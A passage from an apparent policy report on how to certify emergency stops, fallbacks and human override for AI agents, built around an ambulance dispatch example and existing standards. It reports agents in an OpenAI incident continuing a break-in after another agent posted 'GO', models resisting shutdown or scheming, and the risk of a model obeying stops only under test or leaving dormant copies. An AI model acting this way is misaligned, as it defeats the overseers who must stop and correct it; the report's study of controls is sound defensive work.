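OpenAI has since tightened its rules. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being called that the alert is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Uncertainty now leads to a pause. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If both limits had applied on 19 July, a pause would have been due by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

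An agent can do a lot even in half an hour. On the busiest day at Hugging Face, noze counts 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds and 160 every half hour. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. That suits a test run, which is safe when it is off. An ambulance control room could use automatic shutdown only if dispatchers could immediately take over every open call.

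### Stopping without the model's help

In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A kill switch must therefore work without the model's cooperation.

The July incident also shows that an agent's own restraint can be unreliable. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to take part in the break-in. Another reasoned that the next step would be unauthorised harm and paused, but continued after a second agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. This training may make emergencies rarer, but it should not count as a kill switch.

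A reliable stop acts outside the model, by ending the program, cutting the network connection or revoking the credentials. The agent must not have permission to change any of these. Process plants have a similar rule that faults in the normal controller must not be able to disable the shutdown system. A tester would have to check whether any credential the agent holds or could obtain gives access to the switch or to the alarm that prompts people to use it.

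### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Certification combines *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, with an audit of the applicant's controls, according to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* from BSI, the British standards and certification organisation that carries out the audit.

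LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* paraphrases the 49 controls in the version of January 2026. None is named for shutdown or fallback, but several come close:

| Emergency control | Closest requirement in AIUC-1 | In operation or on paper? | Stated interval for outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | A way for people to intervene in real time | In operation | None |
| Degraded mode | Limits on what the agent may do with its tools | In operation | At least every three months |
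| Manual override | Alerts that flag risky outputs so that a person can step in | In operation | None |
| Incident response | Failure plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and false outputs, with named owners | On paper | None |

The requirement for intervention is the most relevant to a kill switch. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists it in the same item as collecting user feedback. A button that lets a customer report a bad answer and pass the conversation to an employee might satisfy much of it. Such a button would not have helped Yue, who needed to end a program on another machine. An auditor could still ask to see an agent stop mid-task, but the published wording does not require this.

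The tests of tool use are the strongest part of the scheme. At least every three months, outside testers check whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, accesses restricted information or makes decisions beyond its remit. Such a test might well have revealed that Replit's agent could delete a live database, but it does not show what happens once prevention has failed. In the earlier calculation, testing a shutdown valve every three months made it more reliable only because each test moved the valve. Testers who already run the agent four times a year could also stop it, at modest extra cost, and record how long the stop took and what the agent left behind.

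The failure plans are documents that assign responsibility and explain how to notify people and repair the damage. Schellman, a firm that audits companies for AIUC-1, groups them with formal approvals and checks on suppliers. LatticeFlow's summary does not mention rehearsing them. A company could have the required document and still fail an exercise because the plan names an employee who has left, although a careful auditor might notice the name.

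AIUC-1 would probably not have covered the OpenAI incident. BSI describes the certificate as evidence that agents are ready for use in businesses, but the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The company seeking the certificate is the auditor's customer and presumably pays for the audit and the tests, so the auditor has a reason to keep it happy, as with California's future IVOs. AIUC's insurance business could offset this, because an insurer that has to pay for the damage loses money when a stop fails, and so would want to know how quickly customers can stop their agents.

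AIUC has proposed collecting some of the necessary data. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC suggests classifying AI incidents by factors including how long detection took and which control prevented or limited the loss. Its list does not include the time from detection to a complete stop. That would have been the most revealing figure for OpenAI's alert of 19 July, since the first attempt to stop the runs came within hours but the last known version ran for ten days.

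### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for *management systems*, the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. A certificate covers the organisation and does not show that any of its products is safe. The standard's controls include documenting how the organisation will monitor and repair its AI systems, and planning how it will inform users about incidents. No control specifically covers a kill switch or a degraded mode, and an organisation may leave out controls if it justifies doing so.

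Much of the work is describing the organisation. Validaitor, which sells software for this purpose, lets users choose from ready-made "internal issues" that affect their AI work and encourages them to adapt the descriptions. This may help a company notice that it has too few engineers on call at weekends, but it does not show how long those engineers would need to stop an agent.

Certifiers normally return every year and repeat the full assessment every three years, at the certified organisation's expense. They look for evidence that the organisation follows its own procedures, so they might ask for the records of a shutdown drill if those procedures require one. If the procedures don't require a drill, the organisation can pass without ever having held one.

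The standard is more useful for the decisions about using a switch. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew about the activity but advised that they did not have to stop the run. The company has since promised clearer rules on when staff must raise an alarm, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. An auditor of management systems could check whether such rules exist and whether staff know them. Testing whether on-call staff would actually stop a run at three in the morning requires an unannounced exercise, but neither AIUC-1's published controls nor ISO/IEC 42001 specifically requires one.

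## What a certification test would cover

A buyer of an AI agent cannot yet get a certificate that requires somebody to stop the agent and time the result. The older schemes also leave out parts of such a test, though not the same parts:

| Case | Control | Pass measure | Operated or only documented? | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | Automatic shutdown | Probability of failure on demand | Operated | At the interval that the reliability calculation assumes |
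| Algorithmic trading in the EU | Kill switch | Orders cancelled "immediately", with no figure in seconds | Operated by the firm, without affecting its live system | Yearly |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots' response to a fault | Reaction within seconds | Partly operated, in a simulator without the other alarms | Before certification |
| Driverless cars (UN Regulation 157) | Minimal-risk manoeuvre and driver override | Warning times, standstill, hazard lights | Operated on track and road | Before approval |
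| EU AI Act | Stop and override | None in figures | Mostly documented | Before sale and after a substantial modification |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown of a large model | No time limit | Operated only in a real emergency | After an order |
| California's recommendations | Shutdown of a large model | Undecided | Demonstrated, in a way still to be defined | Undecided |
| AIUC-1 | Human intervention and limits on tools | No stopping time | In operation | Every three months for tools, no interval for intervention |

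Only process plants combine a numerical target, a working test and a fixed interval between tests, and the shutdown valves they test need no human judgement. None of the eight sets a pass mark for how well ordinary staff cope after a stop.

The test programme below has eight parts, most of which have a precedent in the table. Combining them into one programme and requiring a joint emergency exercise for the certificate are new proposals.

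### Criteria from three documents

The most useful definitions are in ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). A system is controllable if it shows its state to a *controller* (an authorised person or another outside agent) and carries out the controller's instructions. A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and uncertain states count as unsafe. In an *out of control state*, the system cannot receive or carry out instructions, for instance because communication has broken down.

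By this definition, a control room with blank screens is in an unsafe state even if every ambulance is going to the right place, because nobody can tell whether they are. However, the specification is mainly guidance on design and use for organisations of every type. It has a clause on verifying and validating controllability, but its introduction gives only "reasonable" limits of time for control to change hands, so a laboratory would still need somebody to supply a figure.

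The project request for IEEE 7009, a standard on designing systems that fail safely, called for "clear procedures for measuring, testing, and certifying" how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong (IEEE, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, 2017). The scope of the finished standard (IEEE, 2024) no longer includes such procedures. In *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*, Wallace, who chairs the working group, describes the standard as a requirement-based framework for design.

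The standard is free to read, and a certifier could turn its requirements into questions for an applicant. It may also contain some tests, but its published scope doesn't include a certification procedure. IEEE approved a follow-on project in November 2024. The working group's literature search for an extension uses terms such as "near miss" and "root cause", which suggests the extension will cover learning from incidents.

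The most practical advice on fallbacks is for industrial plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners at home and in six other countries, covers systems that control physical equipment, such as dams. It recommends that operators:

- be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control;
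- set performance and safety thresholds below which they go back to the non-AI system;
- ask whether a product can run without constant access to the supplier's cloud;
- specify when AI features can be switched off, and keep control of that switch;
- include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency procedures.

CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A fallback that works when the system is bought may therefore not work three years later. The guidance is voluntary and lets operators set the thresholds. Its worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, has targets for downtime and maintenance costs but none for how quickly the plant must return to manual operation.

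### Scope and safe state

Before any test, the certifier and the applicant agree on the product version, site and connected software that the certificate will cover, and on the faults that the controls must handle. They also record who may stop the system.

A test can easily overlook who has the authority to stop a system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analysed a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents, and found a named authority for expanding the use of a model but none for restricting it. Such a person may well exist inside the companies, but a tester who doesn't know who it is can't check whether they respond when called.

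The applicant then describes the safe state for each fault. ISO/IEC recommends that people be able to observe a state, that it last long enough to test, and that defined steps lead into it. For the ambulance dispatch product, the ranking would be switched off, and staff would see every open call, its waiting time and any crew on the way. The tester compares the list staff see with the telephone system's records, which don't depend on the product.

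### The stop

The tester checks five properties of the stop:

- *Time.* The tester measures from the start of the fault as well as from the press of the button. Carlucci and colleagues identify a stop command that comes too late as a hazard in itself, which slow approval or a delayed warning can cause. A button that works in two seconds is little use if approval takes twenty minutes.
- *Completeness.* The ranking disappears from every screen, and no copy running in the background goes on sending proposals.
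- *Priority.* The stop overrides updates, automatic restarts and other users' commands, but leaves the list of open calls intact.
- *Independence.* The tester freezes the server that runs the model and then presses the button. ISO/IEC similarly treats the AI and the means of controlling it as two separate systems.
- *No unauthorised restart.* The tester reboots the servers, installs a routine update and waits for the next shift to arrive. The ranking must stay off until a named person lifts the stop.

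### The degraded mode

A requirement for a degraded mode should specify a minimum service, a capacity and a duration, for example a number of calls an hour for a number of hours. Otherwise an applicant could pass with a fallback that works for ten minutes on a quiet morning. The test should use the staff on the normal rota, with no extra help.

The switch to the fallback also needs a test. Following CISA's advice on thresholds, the applicant declares how poor the ranking may become before the control room stops using it. The tester then gradually degrades the input data and records when the switch actually happens.

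Past failures are a guide to how long the test should last. The dispatch crash in Victoria lasted almost two hours, so a four-hour test leaves some margin. It wouldn't cover an attack like the one in Fort Worth, which slowed responses for days, so the tester would also have to examine the plans for relieving tired staff.

### Override by ordinary staff

The Boeing crashes suggest that the test should expose ordinary dispatchers to an unannounced fault, such as corrupted location data, and its alarms during a busy simulated shift. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sources. A dispatcher could do this by radioing a crew to ask where it is.

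Some of the simulated shifts should have no fault. Otherwise a dispatcher who rejects every proposal would get a perfect score, even though rejecting good proposals can also delay an ambulance.

The same applies to automatic warnings. Suppose the ranking is wrong in 1 case out of 100, and a warning catches that case but also flags 5 of the 99 correct ones. A tester who counted only the faults caught would give this warning a perfect score, but only one warning in six is justified, and dispatchers may soon ignore them all.

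### Losing the network or the supplier

During another simulated shift, the tester cuts the connection to the model and then tries to stop the product. The main danger is a ranking that stays on the screen after it stops updating, because it looks just like a current one.

It is best to cut the real connection while another system handles the control room's live calls. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris whose requirements seemed satisfied in simulation until tests on physical hardware revealed gaps. It also describes a drone for inspecting mines that must retrace its path and land safely if it loses its signal. A dispatch product cannot make itself safe in this way, so staff must take over when it loses its connection.

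A supplier can also be unavailable for much longer than a network connection. Two Anthropic models were unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, and no exercise can last that long. The tester can have the control room work one shift with a replacement model or no model, then check whether the room's rota and contracts would let it work that way for three weeks.

### Records and recovery

CISA recommends logging the times, inputs and outputs of an AI system under an identity that distinguishes it from people and other machines. To check the records, the tester gives them to someone who was not at the exercise and asks for a timeline. That person should be able to work out what the AI proposed, who stopped it and which crews had already left. The tester then compares the timeline with notes taken during the exercise.

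For the recovery test, the tester leaves the fault in place and asks the supervisor to switch the ranking back on because the shift is busy. The supervisor should refuse, but a product that blocked a restart until two people had confirmed the repair would be safer still. Staff then enter into the system the calls they handled on paper, and the tester checks for missing or duplicate entries.

Recovery is harder to certify for a system that resists being stopped. Gruetzemacher warns that such a system might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once people relax containment. A laboratory can look for known kinds of leftovers, such as extra accounts and scheduled jobs, but it can't prove that none remain.

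### The joint exercise

The final test combines the earlier tests with the operator's own emergency plan, and staff don't know in advance when it will happen. In the scenario, the ranking fails at night, the supplier's emergency contact has to answer, and a neighbouring ambulance service takes over some of the calls. All the callers are simulated, and the tester removes the test data afterwards.

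The maker can't pass the certification test alone, because parts of it involve the control room's staff or connections. The certificate should therefore cover the product in a particular control room, and another control room would have to repeat those parts.

### A worked example with one failure

Suppose a control room with five dispatchers on each shift applies for the certificate. All the pass marks and results in this table are invented:

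| Test | Pass mark (invented) | Result (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Staff can see every open call after a stop | 42 of 42 calls: pass |
| Stop | Ranking gone from every screen within 5 seconds in 300 trials, with no unauthorised restart | Slowest 3.1 seconds, no restart: pass |
| Degraded mode | On paper, staff deal with 60 calls an hour for 4 hours, with never more than 10 calls waiting | 40 calls waiting at the end: **fail** |
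| Override | Each of 20 dispatchers stops following a false ranking within 2 minutes | Slowest 1 minute 50 seconds: pass |
| Loss of network | Outdated ranking disappears within 10 seconds | 6 seconds: pass |
| Records | An outsider can reconstruct the whole stop | Pass |
| Recovery | No restart while the fault remains, and no call lost | Pass |
| Joint exercise | Every caller has a dispatcher throughout | Postponed until the degraded mode passes |

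The failure comes from the time it takes to work on paper. Each call occupies a dispatcher for 6 minutes, so five dispatchers can handle 50 calls an hour. With 60 calls arriving each hour, the queue grows by 10 an hour. After four hours it holds 40 calls, and a new caller would wait 48 minutes unless somebody moved the call up.

A one-hour test would have ended with exactly 10 calls waiting, and the control room would have passed. The control room can't safely switch the product off for long, although the product's software is not at fault.

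A sixth dispatcher would only match the average number of calls, leaving no spare capacity when several arrive at once. Adding two dispatchers instead of one would raise capacity to 70 calls an hour. If they could start within 30 minutes of a stop, the queue would reach about 5 calls and then shrink.

A certifier could make this arrangement a condition of the certificate, once another four-hour test has shown that it works. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a blueprint rather than a working scheme, proposes such conditional approvals. It would score five aspects of an AI system, including how reliably people can override it and shut it down. In high-risk uses, the system would have to reach the minimum score on each. The same rule makes sense here, because a fast stop doesn't compensate for an overloaded fallback.

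### How many trials are enough

The number of stop trials, 300, comes from the following calculation. Let p be the probability that a stop fails. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The *95% upper bound* is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. If p were higher than this bound, n trials would show at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

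Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the tester would need 473 trials with only that one failure to get back below 1%. The tester must also set the number of trials beforehand, because if applicants could start again after every failure, even a poor switch would eventually work 300 times in a row.

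A script can stop the ranking 300 times overnight, but 300 exercises with dispatchers, at one a week, would take almost six years. The override test, which 20 dispatchers passed, shows only that the failure rate is probably below 14%. The certificate should give that figure next to the word "pass".

Trials are independent only if the conditions vary. Pressing the same button 300 times on one server in one night is close to a single trial, because if the login service is working for the first press, it will probably work for the rest. The tester should spread the trials across servers, shifts and levels of load. Dispatchers who had the same instructor may also make the same mistake, so testing 20 of them may count as fewer than 20 independent trials.

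Levy and Perl point out that once an authority has set an acceptable failure rate, everyone can calculate in advance how many samples a test needs. In their example of a car's automatic braking, they adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, with 99% confidence. If the margin of error in the inequality they use had to be as small as that limit, the test would need more than 2 × 10^18 samples. For an emergency stop, an authority would do better to choose a limit that is practical to test.

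### Systems that change or recognise a test

The bound applies only to the version and conditions tested in the trials. After retraining, a stop mechanism outside the model should work as before, but dispatchers may keep looking for the old ranking's mistakes. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar gap in monitoring, where a company replaces a model overnight but leaves its controls calibrated to the old one.

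The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in trials as in real use. A model that could recognise a test might obey 300 stop commands in trials and resist the first real one. The 3/n rule does not account for this, however many trials the tester adds, because every trial measures behaviour under test. This is plausible, since Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which AI systems schemed or pretended to share their developers' aims.

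Models can also be inconsistent without being deceptive. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in the format of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. A stop command that the model has to read and obey could be just as sensitive to its wording, which is another reason to put the stop outside the model.

People also behave differently under test, and dispatchers who expect an exercise will probably watch their screens more closely. The certifier can check for this by comparing the test results with records of real stops. If the slowest stop took 3 seconds in the tests and a real one took 40, the tests were too easy.

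### When to test again

Different changes affect different controls, so most of them don't require a repeat of the whole programme:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The maker retrains or replaces the model | Override, degraded mode and a brief check of the stop |
| The AI gets a new tool or permission, for instance to redirect crews itself | All, starting with the safe state |
| The product moves to a new server, login service or network | Stop, loss of network and recovery |
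| The control room has fewer dispatchers on a shift, or many new ones | Degraded mode, override and joint exercise |
| Calls exceed the highest number tested | Degraded mode and override |
| A real stop fails or comes too late | Every test that could have revealed the problem |

Levy and Perl would require recertification after a material update or a change in how a system is used. The new version would have to meet the same limit as the old one, so a maker couldn't loosen the limit to pass a version that performed worse.

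Some changes are too gradual to trigger any response. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff might grant one exception after another and delete monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, while each reviewer's workload grows. Each step is reasonable, but together they weaken several controls. The analysis relies on public documents, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

A certificate should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, even if nobody reports a change. Until then, the certifier could monitor figures that Carlucci and colleagues recommend collecting, such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number and age of exceptions. They suggest giving auditors the full data and the public only a summary, since the details could help an attacker.

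### The risk of false confidence

A certificate can make people less careful. Dispatchers may check the ranking less often, managers may cut the night shift, and buyers may stop asking questions. Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unsolved problem, so a certificate could suggest more certainty than engineers have. Certified products can also be unsafe, as the Boeing 737 MAX was. Levy and Perl concede that if an authority misjudges the conditions of use, a certificate may show compliance with a flawed measure instead of real safety.

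But people also trust products that nobody has tested. Without the four-hour test, the control room in the example would have relied on a paper fallback that fails its own standard after an hour, and would probably have discovered this during a real outage.

The design of the certificate can reduce the risk. It can list the measured times, the highest load tested and the number of trials, so that a buyer sees more than a seal. Saparning proposes digital certificates that expire, that an authority can suspend or revoke after a serious incident, and that buyers and insurers can check at any time. This helps only if somebody checks, and a control room that can't work without the product may keep using it after the certificate is no longer valid.

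These replies are convincing for faults that a tester can reproduce, such as a frozen server, false location data or a missing supplier. They are much weaker for a model that resists being stopped. The certificate should exclude that case on its first page, because many buyers would assume that a certified kill switch covers it. The danger that managers will cut the night shift is easier to address, because the certificate can lapse whenever the shift gets smaller, until the remaining dispatchers have passed the tests.

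## Which body could run the tests

Certifying emergency controls requires engineers who can freeze a server and assessors who know how control room staff cope under pressure. Few organisations have both. Two US programmes combined some of this expertise to test products for the emergency services, and one also gave buyers a financial reason to care about the results.

### FEMA's evaluations of emergency software

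Domestic Preparedness reports that reviews of Hurricane Katrina found too little technology for coordinating a response, and that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responded with measures including the NIMS Supporting Technology Evaluation Program (STEP). NIMS, the National Incident Management System, is the US template for how agencies work together in an emergency. STEP covered products such as alert systems and software for tracking crews and supplies.

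Eastern Kentucky University managed the testing centre for FEMA. *The NIMS Supporting Technologies Evaluation Program* (Osterloh, Goodson and Foster, 2009) describes a team of three emergency specialists, a test engineer and an analyst, who spent a week on each product. The specialists worked through a scenario, usually in a mock operations centre. If the product used the standard formats for emergency messages, the engineer checked whether it could exchange messages with another company's system. The centre completed 17 evaluations in 2008.

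According to the *National Incident Management System (NIMS) Supporting Technology Evaluation Program (STEP) Guide* (2009), vendors paid no fee and received a report, to which they could add a reply. The results went online whether they were good or bad, and a vendor could not withdraw once installation had begun. A kill-switch certifier would need the same rule against withdrawal, because otherwise a company could leave when a test started to go badly and buyers would never find out.

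STEP issued neither a certificate nor an overall pass or fail, and vendors took part voluntarily. Its reports could also describe functions that the assessors hadn't verified. FEMA's *STEP Evaluation Report ELERTS Campus v2.1.5* (2013) describes a phone app that alerts campus safety staff if a user walking alone lets go of the screen and then doesn't respond for ten seconds. Most of that description came from the vendor, and the assessors verified only the functions their criteria covered, but a buyer could easily have assumed that they had tested the alarm.

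By then the contractor Leidos was running STEP under a slightly different name. Searches in early December 2026 found no later evaluation and no announcement that the programme had ended.

### Radios for emergency responders

Project 25, or P25, is a set of standards meant to let police, fire and ambulance radios from different makers work together. Work on it began in 1989. By 2005, federal grants required new radio systems to comply, but the only evidence of compliance was the makers' own claims, according to Route Fifty's *NIST, Safecom to validate first responder radios for interoperability* (2005).

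Two years later GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that ambiguous standards had led to incompatible products and that nobody had tested compliance. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was nevertheless encouraging agencies to spend grants on P25 radios. Because the grant condition required no test, public agencies paid substantially more for these radios than for others, without proof that they met the standard.

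DHS then set up the P25 Compliance Assessment Program and recognised the first eight laboratories in 2009, according to Urgent Communications' *DHS approves labs for P25 compliance program*. Six of the eight belonged to radio makers, three of them to Motorola. Each had to show that it could operate independently of its owner. This gave DHS skilled laboratories quickly, but engineers at a manufacturer's laboratory would still delay their own employer's product if they failed its radio.

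The laboratory gives the supplier a detailed test report. The supplier uses it to prepare a summary and a signed declaration of compliance, which DHS makes public, according to the Federal Register (2015). *DHS CAP Program Overview (definition from DHS S&T Website)* explains that DHS and the industry avoid the word "certified". The documents show only that a recognised laboratory has tested the features they list. DHS publishes them only after approving them, so a buyer who finds nothing about a radio can't tell whether it failed or was never tested.

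Grants now give buyers a reason to check whether a radio is on a list of approved equipment. An agency reviewing a grant application checks the list too, according to CISA's *SAFECOM Guidance on Emergency Communications Grants Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), but it can also accept proof from the manufacturer. If neither is enough, the agency can ask for more information, grant a waiver or refuse the purchase. CISA warns that compliance alone doesn't guarantee that a radio meets the buyer's needs, and tells buyers to put their own acceptance tests in the contract.

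The programme faced a "critical lack" of laboratories able to test the links between radio networks and the links to dispatchers' consoles, so DHS turned to the Interior Department for testing, ExecutiveGov reports. The programme was still reviewing manufacturers' submissions in 2025, according to APCO's *P25 Compliance Assessment Program Meeting*. In June 2026 DHS announced plans to extend APCO's support contract until 30 November and hold a new competition for the work that year, according to Govly's *Sole Source Extension for Project 25 Compliance Assessment Program Support Services* (2026). Searches in early December found no later notice.

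### Six candidates for testing AI products

The ratings in this table are judgements, based on the cases so far and on how such bodies usually work:

| Body | Independence | Technical skill | Access to the system | Knowledge of emergencies | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | None | Best on its own product | Complete | Often slight | Fast and cheap |
| Accredited private certifier | Moderate, since the client pays | Good where a test method exists | Whatever the contract allows | Must hire it | Fairly fast; the maker pays |
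| Sector regulator | Good, unless it relies on the industry's staff | Strong on the sector, often thin on AI | Can be compulsory | Strong in its own field | Often slow; public money or fees |
| Government AI institute | Good, but weaker if access is voluntary | Strong on frontier models | By agreement, unless a law compels it | Usually slight | A few models at a time; public money |
| Emergency-management agency | Good | Thin on AI | Whatever the maker provides | Best | Months per product; public money |
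| State-licensed auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays | Still unproven | Negotiated, unless a law grants it | Optional | Unknown |

No candidate body is good at every part of testing. The maker of the ambulance dispatch product can run 300 stop trials overnight and knows where every copy is running. Its trials are useful evidence if an outsider chooses the conditions and repeats some of the trials, but the maker shouldn't also decide whether the product passes.

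A private certifier separates those roles more clearly. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the person who decides on a certificate must not have taken part in evaluating the product. The certifier also may not design the products it certifies or advise clients on them. ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to have competent staff, sound methods and a management system that keeps its results reliable. The *Accredited Lab Scope* of Compliance Testing, one of the first eight P25 laboratories, shows that one company can hold both accreditations.

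However, accreditation covers only a stated scope. Compliance Testing's listed tests concern electromagnetic emissions. *NIMS Test Laboratory* reports that STEP's laboratory also met ISO/IEC 17025, but for evaluations involving standard emergency messages. Neither accreditation would show that a laboratory can judge whether dispatchers cope after an AI system is stopped. Somebody first has to write a test method for that, which an accreditor can then assess the laboratory against.

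A sector regulator can demand access and already knows what failure means in its field. Its weakness is staffing, which is why the FAA delegated so much of the 737 MAX's approval to Boeing. The auditors that California plans to designate could bring in new skills, but the state's rules don't require them to know anything about emergencies.

An emergency-management agency would be best at designing the scenario, but STEP was slow. Planning took one to two months and the test a week, then the team had 45 working days to write a draft and the vendor had ten to comment, roughly four or five months in all. An AI system could change before the report was finished, since the developers of the Swedish ambulance tool retrained it twice during a single trial. A tester would therefore have to report results on the emergency stop within days and leave the longer analysis for later.

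### Government testers for the largest models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute specialise in frontier models. In late 2024, under earlier names, they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, measuring the models' skills in areas such as hacking and biology. The companies granted access voluntarily. Both bodies have since studied how attackers can hijack AI agents, and the British institute has built tests of whether a model could copy itself to other machines.

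Those skills are suited to testing whether a model would resist or escape a shutdown, which an ordinary laboratory can't do. They are less useful in an ambulance control room. Like private auditors, an institute that depends on voluntary access is under pressure to stay on good terms with developers, and it can't insist on an unannounced shutdown.

S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, would make access compulsory. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises the programme that the Department of Energy would have to start within 90 days of the bill becoming law:

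- It would cover systems that took more than 10^26 calculations to train.
- Developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights.
- The department would run classified tests, blind evaluations and attacks on the model's safeguards at least as strong as those in the real world. It would also arrange assessments by third parties.
- Nobody could release a covered system, even as free open-source software, unless its developer took part. The fine would be at least $1 million a day.
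- The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

If government testers had the weights, they could run a model on their own machines and try to stop it hundreds of times without disturbing customers. That would show how the model behaves, but the department would need a separate exercise on site to test whether the company can find and stop every copy in its own data centres. The summary mentions containment protocols and loss of control, but no shutdown drill.

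The results would go to the developers, and the department would report to Congress. The summary doesn't mention a certificate that buyers could consult. The maker of the dispatch product would almost certainly fall below the threshold. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee in September 2025, and Legisletter lists no later step.

### Dividing the work

FEMA and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, have already divided this kind of work between them for the equipment that US broadcasters use to receive official emergency alerts and pass them on to the public. FEMA hired Eastern Kentucky University to test the equipment and paid for the first year so that vendors would join sooner, according to TV Technology's *FEMA Selects Lab to Test EAS-CAP Gear*. The programme ended in August 2011.

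The following March, the FCC ruled that FEMA's tests could not replace FCC certification but could serve as evidence for it. FEMA's *IPAWS Guide for Independent Testing of Emergency Alert System Equipment* (2012) made the test procedures available to independent laboratories. To run the tests for FCC certification, a laboratory needed accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 and an agreement with FEMA for access to its test system. FEMA supplied the tests, laboratories ran them, accreditors checked the laboratories, and the FCC decided which equipment broadcasters could use.

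In those tests, engineers sent messages to the equipment faster than it could process them, but they only recorded what happened, and the result didn't count towards conformity. A kill switch tested the same way would pass even if it failed under load.

For the dispatch product, the work could be divided like this:

- *Requirements.* The emergency-management agency and the ambulance services set the minimum service after a stop, the scenarios and the time limits. A standards body turns these into a test method.
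- *Testing.* An accredited laboratory tests the software once for each version. Assessors with experience of dispatch run the exercises in each control room.
- *Decision.* A certifier that did not run the tests issues or refuses the certificate.
- *Accreditation.* The national accreditor checks the laboratory and the certifier, and watches some of the exercises.
- *Enforcement.* The health regulator decides whether a service may use an uncertified product, and can order a new test after an incident.

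The split between laboratory and control room matters because of the staff time involved. STEP's five people spent a combined 25 working days on each product, not counting planning and reports. If 500 control rooms each needed the same effort every year, the work would take 12,500 working days, or about 57 full-time assessors at 220 days each. A single national laboratory would struggle with that, but regional teams could share the exercises.

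In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) argue that responsibilities should reflect who actually controls a model, its interfaces, its permissions and its applications. By that principle, the ambulance service should answer for its staffing and the model's developer for its own shutdown. The certifier would need evidence from both.

### The case for a single public body

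A divided scheme can be slow. Twenty years passed between the start of work on P25 and the first recognised laboratories. A new P25 test still has to go from the drafters of the standard through a steering committee, the industry association that publishes it and an advisory panel before DHS puts it into use. If a kill switch failed in an unexpected way, a similar process could keep the old test in force for months.

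A single public agency could write the requirements, run the tests and order an unsafe product off the market. Its staff would see the incident reports and could change a test the same week. It would not need clients, and with the right legal powers it could demand a list of a system's running copies, which a private auditor has to negotiate for. The public would also know whom to blame, whereas in a divided scheme the laboratory can say it followed the method and the standards body can say it never saw the product.

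Scarce expertise strengthens the argument, because splitting a few experts among four organisations may leave none of them with enough. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation and verification.

An agency that tests against its own requirements would struggle to notice when one is wrong. If it had assumed that dispatchers react within ten seconds, its tests would probably be based on the same assumption. The guidance behind the 737 MAX was based on a similar assumption about reaction times. After a fatal failure, the agency would be investigating its own decision to certify the system. The whole scheme would also depend on that one agency. By contrast, when FEMA's programme for alert equipment closed, independent laboratories could take over its procedures because other bodies already handled accreditation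 and enforcement.

The better choice depends on the product. Frontier models come from a few developers, and testing them involves secrets and rare skills, so a single public tester with compulsory access makes sense, provided that another body investigates its failures. Dispatch products run in many control rooms and mostly fail in ordinary ways, so a divided scheme's capacity justifies the extra coordination.

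### Why anyone would apply

Some industries certify their products without pressure from government. In 2010 a NIST official told Congress that makers of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices had a formal certification programme while makers of public safety radios did not, according to Security Management's *Interoperable Communications Technologies Need Uniform Testing Standards, Official Says* (2010). Makers of AI systems can't expect the same commercial reward for testing kill switches, because a broken one goes unnoticed until somebody needs it, whereas customers notice at once when a Wi-Fi device doesn't connect.

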